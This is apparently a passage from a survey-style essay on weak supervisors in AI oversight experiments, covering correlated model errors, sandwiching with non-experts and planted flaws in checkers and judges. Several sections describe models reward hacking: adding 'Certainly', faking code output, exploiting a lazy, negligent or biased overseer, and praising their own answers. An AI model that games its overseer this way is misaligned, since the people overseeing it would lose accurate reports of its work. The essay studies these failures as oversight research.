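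Turning off reasoning does not weaken every judge equally. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges on text and images, found that reasoning clearly helped 8B models but did little for larger ones and could amplify their biases. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), Qwen3-32B checked an AI agent's proposed actions with reasoning on and off. The model became worse at telling good actions from bad ones as the material grew longer. This decline was steeper with reasoning on in a retail setting, but reasoning made no difference in a second setting. Experimenters therefore have to measure a supervisor's performance on their own task before calling it weak.

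The switch may also fail to remove the reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash keep thinking when told not to. They can reason explicitly in the text before their final answer, so experimenters need to check that text as well as the setting.

Even when a model's reasoning is successfully switched off, the model keeps its knowledge. A judge that answers immediately may still recognize a false claim about chemistry if the strong model would. It therefore better represents an overseer who knows the subject but doesn't work through the argument than one who has never studied the subject.

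### Copies and close relatives

An older or smaller model from the same family differs from the strong model in more ways than a weakened copy does. Each model in OpenAI's series, for example, had its own weights. A larger model may not contain the smaller one's features or be able to reproduce its errors exactly, whereas M_d can reproduce those of M_k. An older model may also have learned from different data. Several judge experiments from 2026 choose the supervisor and strong model from one family, which reduces these differences but does not eliminate them.

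Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much more often related models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 13%. Having the same developer raised this agreement rate by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. The rate was also higher for models of similar size and for more accurate models.

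Some models in the same family are almost copies of each other. On a second set of questions, when a Llama model that handles images and an earlier text-only Llama model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. The developer had built the image model from a closely related text model. The family name alone is therefore a poor guide to how independent a supervisor is from the strong model, and experimenters would do better to measure how often the two models' errors match.

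### Shared blind spots

The main objection to using a copy is that it may be unable to notice the strong model's mistakes. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which tested how models evaluate sources, three Claude models and Qwen3 32B trusted sources with impossible statistics almost exactly as much as sources with valid ones, whether reasoning was on or off. If one of these models were supervised by a copy with reasoning switched off, neither would be likely to catch an impossible statistic.

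PGR would not reveal such a problem, because questions that both models get wrong don't contribute to the gap it measures. A student could have a PGR of 1 and keep every mistake it shares with its supervisor.

To measure shared errors, researchers have to allow for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard measure, error consistency, subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement:

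k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, k would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means complete overlap.

Goel and colleagues refined this measure into CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities each model assigns to all the options. A model that assigns 51% to an answer therefore no longer counts as identical to one that assigns 99%.

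They used CAPA to study nine AI judges, each of which marked free-form answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Better models also tend to resemble good judges, but the relationship remained after controlling for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% to 41%.

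A judge made from a copy of the strong model is likely to show an extreme form of this bias. If it approves a wrong answer, the cause may be the missing ability or a mistake that both versions make. Experimenters can separate these causes by having the unmodified model judge the same answers. If the unmodified model also approves a wrong answer, the missing ability cannot be the cause.

Similarity also matters for labelers, since students tended to gain less from weak labels when they were more similar to their supervisor. Goel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy. One reason is that a different kind of supervisor may know things that the student does not. Students trained on weak labels correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the strong model got wrong even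 after training on correct answers.

A copy of the strong model with an ability removed knows little that the strong model doesn't. Experiments with such copies may therefore underestimate what the strong model could learn from people, who know some things it does not. However, the evidence is only correlational. To show that similarity between supervisor and student causes smaller gains, researchers would have to make one model less similar to the other without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues regard as an open problem.

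### Whether people's errors overlap as much

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models on 3,957 questions from tasks such as checking facts and detecting deception. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, two models from different companies. The errors of a model and a copy of it would presumably be even more correlated.

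The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions. That share depends on the choice of tasks, since the researchers had excluded datasets on which a model scored 70% or more. The share was 8.9% in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5 mini beat the human groups 69% to 50%. As models improve, they may make fewer errors that people can correct, even if people and models still make different kinds of mistakes.

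Human and model mistakes can also be alike. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and 46 language models on everyday reasoning problems and found that changing a single word could make both more or less accurate. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that language models' errors fall into categories much as people's do, although the order of the problems affected people more consistently. Errors in similar categories may still occur on different questions, and how well one can catch the other's errors depends on whether both get the same questions wrong.

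Overlap also depends on how people work. Shi and colleagues found that raters shown three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, were right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. The researchers did not establish that they had assigned raters at random, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference. Still, a person who relies on a model's suggestions may make the same mistakes as the model, much as a copy would. The form of the help also seems to matter. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 fact-checking study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, found that people relied too heavily on an assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only search results and evidence.

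## Supervisors with deliberately chosen errors

Experimenters can make a weak supervisor by starting from the correct answers and choosing which errors to introduce. This gives them more control than using a small model or a weakened copy, whose mistakes result from its weakness. They can keep the number of errors constant and change only which cases are wrong, or give a judge a single flaw and see whether a model in training learns to exploit it.

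### Six sets of labels with the same error rate

Burns and colleagues used this approach to test how much the structure of a supervisor's errors matters. For each language dataset in the test, they prepared six sets of labels. A small model produced one set in the usual way. They made the other five by flipping just enough of the correct labels to match the small model's error rate. The table shows where they put the errors and what a student would have to learn to copy them.

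| Which labels are wrong | What copying the errors requires |
|---|---|
| Those the small model gets wrong | Predicting where a smaller model fails |
| A random selection | Memorizing individual questions |
| Those on the longest questions | Reversing the answer when the question is long |
| Those on the shortest questions | Reversing the answer when the question is short |
| Those the strong ceiling model is least sure about | Reversing the answer when the question is hard |
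| Those the strong ceiling model gets right with most confidence | Reversing the answer when it seems most obvious |

All six sets were equally accurate, but the students' PGR varied widely between sets. The effect of methods for improving the students also varied widely, so the best method for one kind of supervisor may not be the best for another.

Students learned the supervisor's errors much sooner when the errors were on the longest questions than when they came from the small model. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

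Suppose the longest 30% of questions have wrong labels. A student can fit every label by answering the shorter questions correctly and reversing its answers to the long ones. It then scores 70% on similar test questions, the same as its supervisor, so its PGR is 0. If the errors are random instead, no simple rule fits the wrong labels, so a student that learns the task can score well above 70%.

Training for longer works better when the label errors are random, and stopping early works better when they follow a simple rule. Someone without the correct answers would not know which kind of error the labels contain, so they would find it harder to decide when to stop training.

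How easily a student can copy its supervisor's errors matters even when the errors stay the same. In the test that wrote the supervisor's verdict into each question, the researchers kept the small model's labels and only added "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same words with "incorrect". The student could then copy the supervisor's mistakes just by reading, and the average PGR fell close to zero. On several tasks, however, the confidence loss still helped students improve on their supervisor.

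### Which errors a student inherits

What a student learns depends on both its own abilities and its supervisor's errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works out this relationship exactly for a simple kind of student.

A complete set of predictions can be represented as a point in space. The squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. The correct values are at point f, and the supervisor's labels are at f + e, where e is the supervisor's error. The student can reach only some points because its features can represent only some patterns. Training takes it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor's labels.

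The supervisor's error has two parts, Pe, which the student can represent, and Qe, which it cannot. These are at right angles to each other, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

supervisor's squared error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's squared error = A + ‖Pe‖²

Here A is the squared error the student would still have after training on correct labels. The student inherits all of Pe and none of Qe, so it beats its supervisor only if ‖Qe‖² is larger than A.

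Li and Cai illustrate this with a two-dimensional example in which the student can move only along an east–west road. The target is √2 units north of the road, so A is 2. In one case, the supervisor's labels are 2 units north and 1 unit east of the target, so its squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. The student cannot leave the road, so it copies only the eastward error and ends up 1 unit too far east, with a squared error of 2 + 1 = 3.

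In the other case, the labels are 1 unit north and 2 units east of the target. The supervisor's squared error is still 5, but the student's is 2 + 4 = 6, so the student is worse than its supervisor. Correct labels would have given the student a squared error of 2 in both cases. The PGR calculated from these squared errors is about 0.67 in the first case and −0.33 in the second. Someone who knew only that the supervisor's squared error was 5 and the floor was 2 could conclude only that the student's squared error was between 2 and 7.

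Some students only partly fit their labels, so a wrong label can train them better than a correct one. If the correct value is 1 and the student predicts half the value of its label, a correct label produces a prediction of 0.5, while a label of 2 produces a prediction of 1.

The theory fits the experiment with M_k, the classifier that used only some of the student's features. The student could represent all of M_k's error, and it hardly improved on M_k. The related paper *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) separates the effect of random label noise from that of misleading patterns in the training data. In its analysis, how much the student inherits from its supervisor depends on how similarly the two models represent the relevant features.

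Li and Cai also show that the supervisors' labels alone are not enough to predict whether a student will outperform its supervisor. They construct two situations with the same labels and students but different correct answers. One supervisor's student does better than the supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Telling the situations apart requires some correct labels, which may be unavailable where oversight matters most.

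These exact results hold only for squared error and for linear students, such as a linear layer trained on top of a frozen network. They are only approximate when the whole network is fine-tuned. All the experiments are synthetic. In one artificial group of supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when errors favored no particular direction and 0.34 when they were more structured. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors differ in this way.

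### Errors that a model can trigger

Unlike a student trained on fixed labels, a model trained on a judge's scores can change which questions its supervisor gets wrong, because it writes the answers that the judge evaluates. If some feature of an answer leads the judge to score it too highly, training makes that feature more common in the model's answers.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a program that checked answers to sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Language models learned by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat whatever the program accepted. Moderate random errors mostly slowed their learning. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

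Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. In one version, the program accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and in another, any answer that contained "python". *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% without planted errors. In the "Certainly" version, the model put the word in front of mostly correct arithmetic. In the "python" version, it wrote something that looked like code and made up the output, and training reinforced this habit at the expense of real calculation.

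The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted very few wrong answers at first could still make performance collapse completely once the model found the trigger. Egashira and colleagues also tested checkers that accepted near misses. Performance could collapse when the accepted range lay unevenly around the correct answer, but it only leveled off when the range was even, although the even range had a higher error rate.

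Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than how often they occur. But random errors are not always harmless. In one study they review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a set of math problems, compared with 76% without reversed rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

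### Planted flaws in a word game

The experiments in *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* use flaws modeled on human ones, unlike the checkers in these arithmetic tests, which had flaws that no person would have. The task is a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model, Llama-2 7B, sees six good words and four bad words and gives a one-word clue. A simple program then guesses words, from most to least similar to the clue, until it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses.

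During training, the model does not receive the true score. Its reward comes from an overseer, a short program that estimates the score by comparing words with the clue. An overseer without flaws calculates the score exactly and serves as the reference. The researchers also wrote three flawed versions:

- a lazy overseer ignores two of the six good words, so it sometimes underestimates the score;
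- a negligent overseer ignores two of the four bad words, so it sometimes overestimates the score;
- a biased overseer halves the similarity between the clue and two of the bad words, which also leads to overestimates.

The researchers compare these flaws to the ways a person might misjudge a draft law. The person might not think through all its benefits, might miss a detail with legal consequences, or might be too attached to one provision to judge it fairly.

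In some runs, the model also earned extra reward for clues that the flawed overseer rated more highly than the reference overseer did. This pressure to deceive is a stress test. Without it, a method may work only because the model never happened to find the flaw. The table shows average results over 4,096 new games.

| Overseer | Pressure to deceive | True score | Overseer's estimate | Overseer's accuracy (%) |
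|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | With or without | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100 |
| Lazy | No | 3.06 | 2.40 | 49 |
| Lazy | Yes | 2.71 | 2.30 | 66 |
| Negligent | No | 2.78 | 4.22 | 43 |
| Negligent | Yes | 1.73 | 4.00 | 25 |
| Biased | No | 2.69 | 4.26 | 41 |
| Biased | Yes | 1.46 | 3.94 | 22 |

Without the added pressure, the three flawed overseers were about equally accurate, but the lazy one trained the best model. It also underestimated that model's score, which is safer than overestimating it. Under pressure, the lazy overseer's model got worse, and its true score fell toward the overseer's low estimate, which made the overseer more accurate. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well an overseer trains a model.

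With the negligent and biased overseers, the true score tended to level off during training while the overseer's estimate kept rising. Under pressure to deceive, the true score rose at first and then fell. When the overseer ignored just one bad word, moderate pressure lowered the true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's estimate by only about 0.05.

The researchers then gave the overseers two kinds of help. In the first, the model listed the good words its clue was meant to suggest, and the overseer only had to check those. The researchers call this setup consultancy, although nobody assigns the model a wrong answer to defend. It removed the effect of laziness. In the second, another model pointed out bad words that the guesser might choose before one of the listed words, and the overseer checked these criticisms. This removed the effects of both laziness and negligence.

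Neither kind of help corrected the bias, because the biased overseer still had to make the final comparisons. Without help, the negligent and biased overseers were about equally accurate, at 43% and 41%. With criticisms to check, their accuracies rose to 91% and 72%, and the true scores were 2.95 and 2.60. Under pressure to deceive, the true scores were 2.87 and 2.40. No one could have predicted from unaided accuracy alone which overseer the criticisms would help more.

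The way the researchers wrote the programs determines which flaws each kind of help removes, so the results do not show that criticism would make a negligent person careful. The methods with help also used twice as many training steps, and each step with criticisms needed about twice the computing power of a step in which the model only listed its words. The results are more useful for showing how much damage remains when the help does not match the flaw.

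### A language model as a judge with one planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a more realistic judge. Qwen3.5-27B scored a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on health questions and instruction-following tasks. The smaller model trained on this score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer had a particular feature: a specific word, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a certain format. The score without the bonus served as the reference.

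In six of the eight combinations of task and bias, the model learned to collect the bonus while the reference score stalled or fell. On the instruction tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for specific words around step 116 of training and the bonus for self-praise around step 478. The model tended to exploit features sooner if they appeared more often in good answers early in training, probably because it was already learning them along with the task.

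The damage was sometimes large. On a health test, the model scored 42.8 before training. Training with the ordinary judge raised that score to 47.4, whereas training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

In the two remaining combinations, the model did not exploit the bias during the experiment. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rewarded features appeared too rarely in those tasks for the model to find them in time. The model's ability may also matter. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and it was slow to exploit the format bonus even after discovering it. A more capable model might exploit the same judge sooner, so a flaw that seems harmless with a weak model still needs testing with a stronger one.

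The reference here is less reliable than in the word game. It is the score that the same language model gives without the planted bias, and that model may have other biases that nobody has measured.

### Whether people make such errors

Experimenters have more control over a supervisor with planted errors than over other weak supervisors. They know every flaw in advance and can repeat a run with a flaw removed to tell whether that flaw caused a result. But they have to guess which flaws future human supervisors will have, with little evidence to guide them.

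Random errors are probably the least realistic choice. Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to choose error patterns from which students generalize well, such as random noise, but that these are very unlike the human errors they want to study. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) found that labels produced by models resembled human labels more closely than labels with independent random errors did. This supports using small models as supervisors, although the researchers found it harder to control the number of errors in model-produced labels.

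Another option is to use real human mistakes. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, labeled two standard collections of images. However, naming everyday objects in pictures is well within human ability, so mistakes on this task may have little in common with those of an expert trying to check work that no human fully understands.

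Difficulty ratings offer a partial solution. Lichess rates its chess puzzles by how well people do on them. Burns and colleagues used these ratings to train models only on easy puzzles, with correct answers. This represents a supervisor who labels easy cases correctly and leaves hard ones unlabeled. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above, they did about as well as before training or slightly worse. The test doesn't cover a supervisor who also mislabels some hard puzzles, as a real one might.

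Planted errors can also be more consistent than human ones. In the set with errors on the longest questions, every one of those questions has a wrong label. A tired person who guessed the answers to long yes/no questions would get about half of them right, and the mistakes would follow no simple rule that the student could learn. The negligent overseer ignores two bad words in every game, while a person may skim one document and read the next one carefully. These experiments may therefore make human errors look easier to learn or exploit than they are.

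People make errors that a model can learn to trigger, even when nobody has planted them. For example, one model exploited a consistent weakness in human ratings by making a simulated robotic hand only appear to grasp an object.

Experimenters could combine control with realism by having people answer difficult questions with known answers, then flipping the correct labels on only the questions those people got wrong. They could train one student on these labels and another on labels with the same number of random errors. The difference between the two students would show how much the pattern of human mistakes matters, at least on questions people can already check.

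## People who lack the subject knowledge

Experimenters can get a weak human supervisor by asking people about a subject they have never studied. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022, in the first sandwiching experiment.

### Exam questions and a five-minute reading test

One arm of the experiment used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions that come largely from practice exams for high school students, undergraduates and professionals. One question asks for the legal name of a deed clause that limits how a buyer may divide farmland, which most people would not know. The other arm used QuALITY reading questions with a five-minute limit, so its participants lacked time rather than knowledge.

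Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited five people for each arm. Every participant answered 100 questions with the help of a chatbot and then a different 100 alone, without searching the web. The chatbot was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful.

Participants saw a chat window beside the question, its four options and a five-step scale for their confidence. The chatbot received the question only if participants typed or pasted it in, so they had to decide what to ask. Because the chatbot tended to stick to its earlier mistakes, a reset button cleared its memory but left the old conversation on the screen, so participants could ask again and look for contradictions. In the reading arm, the chatbot had the full text of the story. When time ran out, the interface submitted the selected answer.

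Participants learned the correct answer after each question so that they could find out which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. People overseeing superhuman AI would get no such feedback. The feedback also removes one of the main difficulties that sandwiching is meant to test, which is whether non-experts can tell when their method is reliable enough. It seems to have had little effect on the scores, because accuracy with the chatbot rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. But participants may have learned how far to trust the chatbot within the first few questions, which a comparison of the two halves could miss.

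The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Chatbot, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Chatbot, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people combined, alone | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Four people combined, with the chatbot | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (exams) or untimed readers (reading) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

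The chatbot did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version a preference model scored highest. People working with the chatbot beat that result by about 10 percentage points in both arms.

The combined rows show results with each person's vote weighted by confidence. On the exam questions, four people without help did as well as the chatbot at its best, so a small group was no longer weaker than the chatbot. The 90% for experts is the benchmark makers' estimate of what a committee of specialists would score. No experts took part in the experiment, which used the answer key to check answers.

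### How participants checked the chatbot

On the exam questions, participants learned to trust the chatbot on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking about the question itself, so that a false answer would not influence them early on. Some asked whether each option was true or false, resetting the chatbot each time. In the reading arm, the most reliable method was to ask for a quotation and then search the story for it.

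The exam participants had no text to search, so they could only draw on what they already knew and check whether the chatbot's answers were consistent. A model that makes the same mistake every time would pass that check. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded confident and plausible.

Help from the chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the reading questions. Combined answers with 99% confidence, the highest possible, were correct only 81% of the time on exams and 88% on reading. This overconfidence is a serious weakness for sandwiching, because non-experts who relied on their own confidence would often stop too soon.

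### The participants who were too good

The results cover only four of the five people in each arm. Without the chatbot, the fifth exam participant scored 84% and the fifth reading participant 89%, both well above the chatbot's best result. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but their other interactions with the two participants suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. The researchers excluded both because sandwiching requires supervisors who lack something the model can provide.

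Excluding the strongest participants widens the chatbot's lead. With all five people included, the unaided averages would be about 63% on exams and 57% on reading, and the chatbot's best method would lead by about 3 and 10 points instead of 8 and 18. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions also make it harder to observe cases in which the chatbot fails to help.

An experimenter cannot set a person's knowledge the way they can choose a small model's size. Whether a person is weak also depends on the task, and the experimenter may find out only by testing them. Screening volunteers beforehand on separate questions would avoid selecting participants by their results in the experiment, and would show how many volunteers are suitable. If one in five already outperforms the model, the task may be a poor one for studying oversight.

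### Answering what they know and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data from this experiment and from a replication by the same team. On the exam questions, participants sent the chatbot more messages before wrong answers than before correct ones, with averages of 5.6 and 4.5 in the original experiment and 5.8 and 3.6 in the replication. The reading data showed no such pattern.

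They suggest that exam participants partly used a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the chatbot's. This could score higher than either the person or the chatbot alone, without anyone evaluating an argument.

A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could explain the participants' whole improvement. Suppose they knew the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guessed among the four options on the rest. They would score 43 + 57/4, or about 57%, as they did alone. If they instead accepted the chatbot's answer whenever they did not know, and it was right on 57% of those questions, they would score 43 + 0.57 × 57, or about 75%, as they did with its help.

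The close match is partly luck, since the chatbot was probably less accurate on the questions that people found hard. Longer conversations may also have ended in wrong answers more often simply because harder questions took longer. The participants' notes do describe real attempts to cross-examine the chatbot. The message counts alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but the calculation shows that an 18-point gain does not prove that people were catching the chatbot's mistakes.

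The difference matters more as models improve. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, the same strategy would score about 97%, but the participants would miss most of the chatbot's errors. If the chatbot also knew everything the participants knew, their input would not improve its answers.

### Two experiments on unfamiliar subjects

To make the strategy less useful, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two options.

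In the first experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered one question per subject. They gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 without using the web, and then answered again. Their instructions included the techniques that had seemed to help Bowman's participants. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked before the experiment, had answered exactly three correctly.

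Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting GPT-3.5's original answer. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but their final score implies that they incorrectly answered about 100 of the 576 that it had got right.

Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught mistakes. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had been wrong beforehand but gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself, combined useful information from several questions, or did both. A deceptive model, or one whose wrong answers were consistent, would be harder to catch this way.

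Half of the participants also read an argument for each option before the conversation, much as in a one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others 69%, but reading the arguments did not significantly increase how much participants improved from first to final answer. In an unplanned analysis, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate when GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. Debate may therefore help most when oversight is needed, though a preregistered test would have to confirm this.

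The second experiment gave people more time and let them consult outside evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. In a form of open consultancy, GPT-4 argued for the answer it had chosen, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools. Half of them also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written.

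| Group | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74 |
| GPT-4's answer, its list of points to check and web research | 73 |
| Web research only (10 people) | 73 |
| GPT-4's answers alone | 75 |

Neither the research nor the list improved on accepting what GPT-4 said. The list may have failed because it was poor. Subject experts judged only about 40% of its points likely to guide a non-expert well. Among the ten people who saw no AI answer, two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores among people without special knowledge also varied widely in Bowman's experiment.

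Participants stated their confidence before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after their research. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of the experiment, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. GPT-4's argument for a wrong answer might contain several true statements, and people who verified one of them may have come to trust the conclusion.

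Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 went wrong on questions where web pages would mislead anyone. Researchers could test this by comparing the confidence of people who research the same questions with and without seeing GPT-4's answer. The web research was still of some use, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

In the published version, Recchia and colleagues (2026) say that these null results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested and provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. The questions had only two options, and participants' effort may have varied. The results still provide a useful baseline, since a method that does no better than simply deferring to the model has not yet provided oversight.

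### Weakness that web access does not remove

The ten people who had only the web did nearly as well as GPT-4, so they could apparently look up some of the knowledge they lacked. David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry released in 2023, to prevent this. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, skilled non-experts scored only 34% after spending more than 30 minutes on a question with unrestricted web access. Specialists with doctorates in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes.

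A score of 34% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the non-experts either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about 12% of the answers. The same calculation gives 46% for the web-only group, whose questions had two options.

GPQA's non-experts would therefore gain very little by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. With a model that was right 60% of the time, they would reach about 65%. If an oversight method raised their score well above the model's, it would probably have done so by helping them evaluate the answers. These non-experts had no AI assistance, however, so their scores are a baseline for an oversight experiment rather than a result of one.

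People who lack subject knowledge stay weak for longer than Bowman's timed readers, who only needed to finish the story to catch up. Half an hour with a search engine did not teach GPQA's non-experts enough chemistry. People who will have to oversee superhuman AI are more likely to resemble the non-experts.

### When experts fall behind

Sandwiching also needs experts who outperform the model, and on many tests they no longer do. Language models have passed 90% on MMLU, the figure Bowman and colleagues used for experts. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions, LabIndex lists June 2026 scores of 94.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 93.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with 81.3% for experts. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives the expert score on Diamond as 65%, but LabIndex lists that figure separately from the Diamond result, so using it overstates the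 models' lead.

Experimenters can partly replace experts with the answer key, as Bowman and colleagues did. But specialists write the key, and they make mistakes. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the Diamond questions may be invalid. When a model scores 94%, many of its apparent errors may be errors in the key, and few real errors are left for a supervisor to catch.

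An experimenter could use an older model that still makes plenty of mistakes. Experts would then outperform the model again, as sandwiching requires, but the experiment wouldn't show whether people could catch the rarer and perhaps subtler errors of current models.

Another option is to use questions whose answers are already on record, so that no expert has to judge them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does this by asking for the gender of blog post authors, which the dataset records. In mathematics, a program that checks formal proofs could replace the experts. These substitutes work only for tasks with a clear answer, the tasks Cotra considered least in need of sandwiching.

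Experts still have an advantage over AI models in some open-ended professional work. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. People from outside the field could try to supervise these models, and Epoch's staff could then check the results. This would be closer to Cotra's original proposal than a multiple-choice test would be, but grading by hand is slow, and the staff may not stay ahead of the models for long.

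### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Even when no single expert can solve a problem, several specialists may each know part of what is needed. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but certain that it is not a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

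Suppose a question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The experimenter picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is in their field. If the specialist says yes, the experimenter knows the correct answer. Otherwise, the experimenter can rule out one wrong answer, which is equally likely to be any of the wrong answers.

The experimenter then looks at the questions on which the specialist said no and counts how often the model avoided the answer that the specialist had ruled out. Call this share q, and call the model's true accuracy A. A correct model always avoids the ruled-out answer. A wrong one has picked one of K − 1 wrong answers, so it hits the ruled-out one with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

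1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, and nobody needs to know the correct answers to calculate this.

These judgments contain less information than correct answers, so the experimenter needs more of them. An estimate from n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) ruled-out answers is as precise as one from n correct answers. That is nearly four times as many answers for the model in the example, and 71 times as many for a model that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

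Yin and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. On questions from US medical licensing exams, 300 ruled-out answers gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.67% over three runs, while the full answer key gave 92.66%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average estimate was 77%, close to the 78% from the full answer key, but the standard deviation between runs was 12 points. Combining a few correct answers with many ruled-out ones gave more stable estimates.

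They also used the ruled-out answers as a training signal. Automated search programs built systems of AI agents and kept the designs that scored best against these answers. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on science, math and medical questions. The researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better, so the advantage may be somewhat inflated.

The researchers generated every judgment from an answer key instead of asking cardiologists or other specialists, so the judgments contained no mistakes. Real specialists would make some, and the formula multiplies their errors. Suppose a model answers every question correctly, but the specialist wrongly rules out the right answer in 2% of cases. Then q is 0.98, and the estimated accuracy is 94% with four options per question and 70% with 16.

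The method also assumes that each answer belongs to exactly one field. If a disease affects both the heart and the kidneys, two specialists might both say yes, or both say no because the case looks unlike those they usually see. The researchers acknowledge that fields can overlap and that experts may be biased or unsure. They point to existing methods for labels with these problems but have not yet added them to their own.

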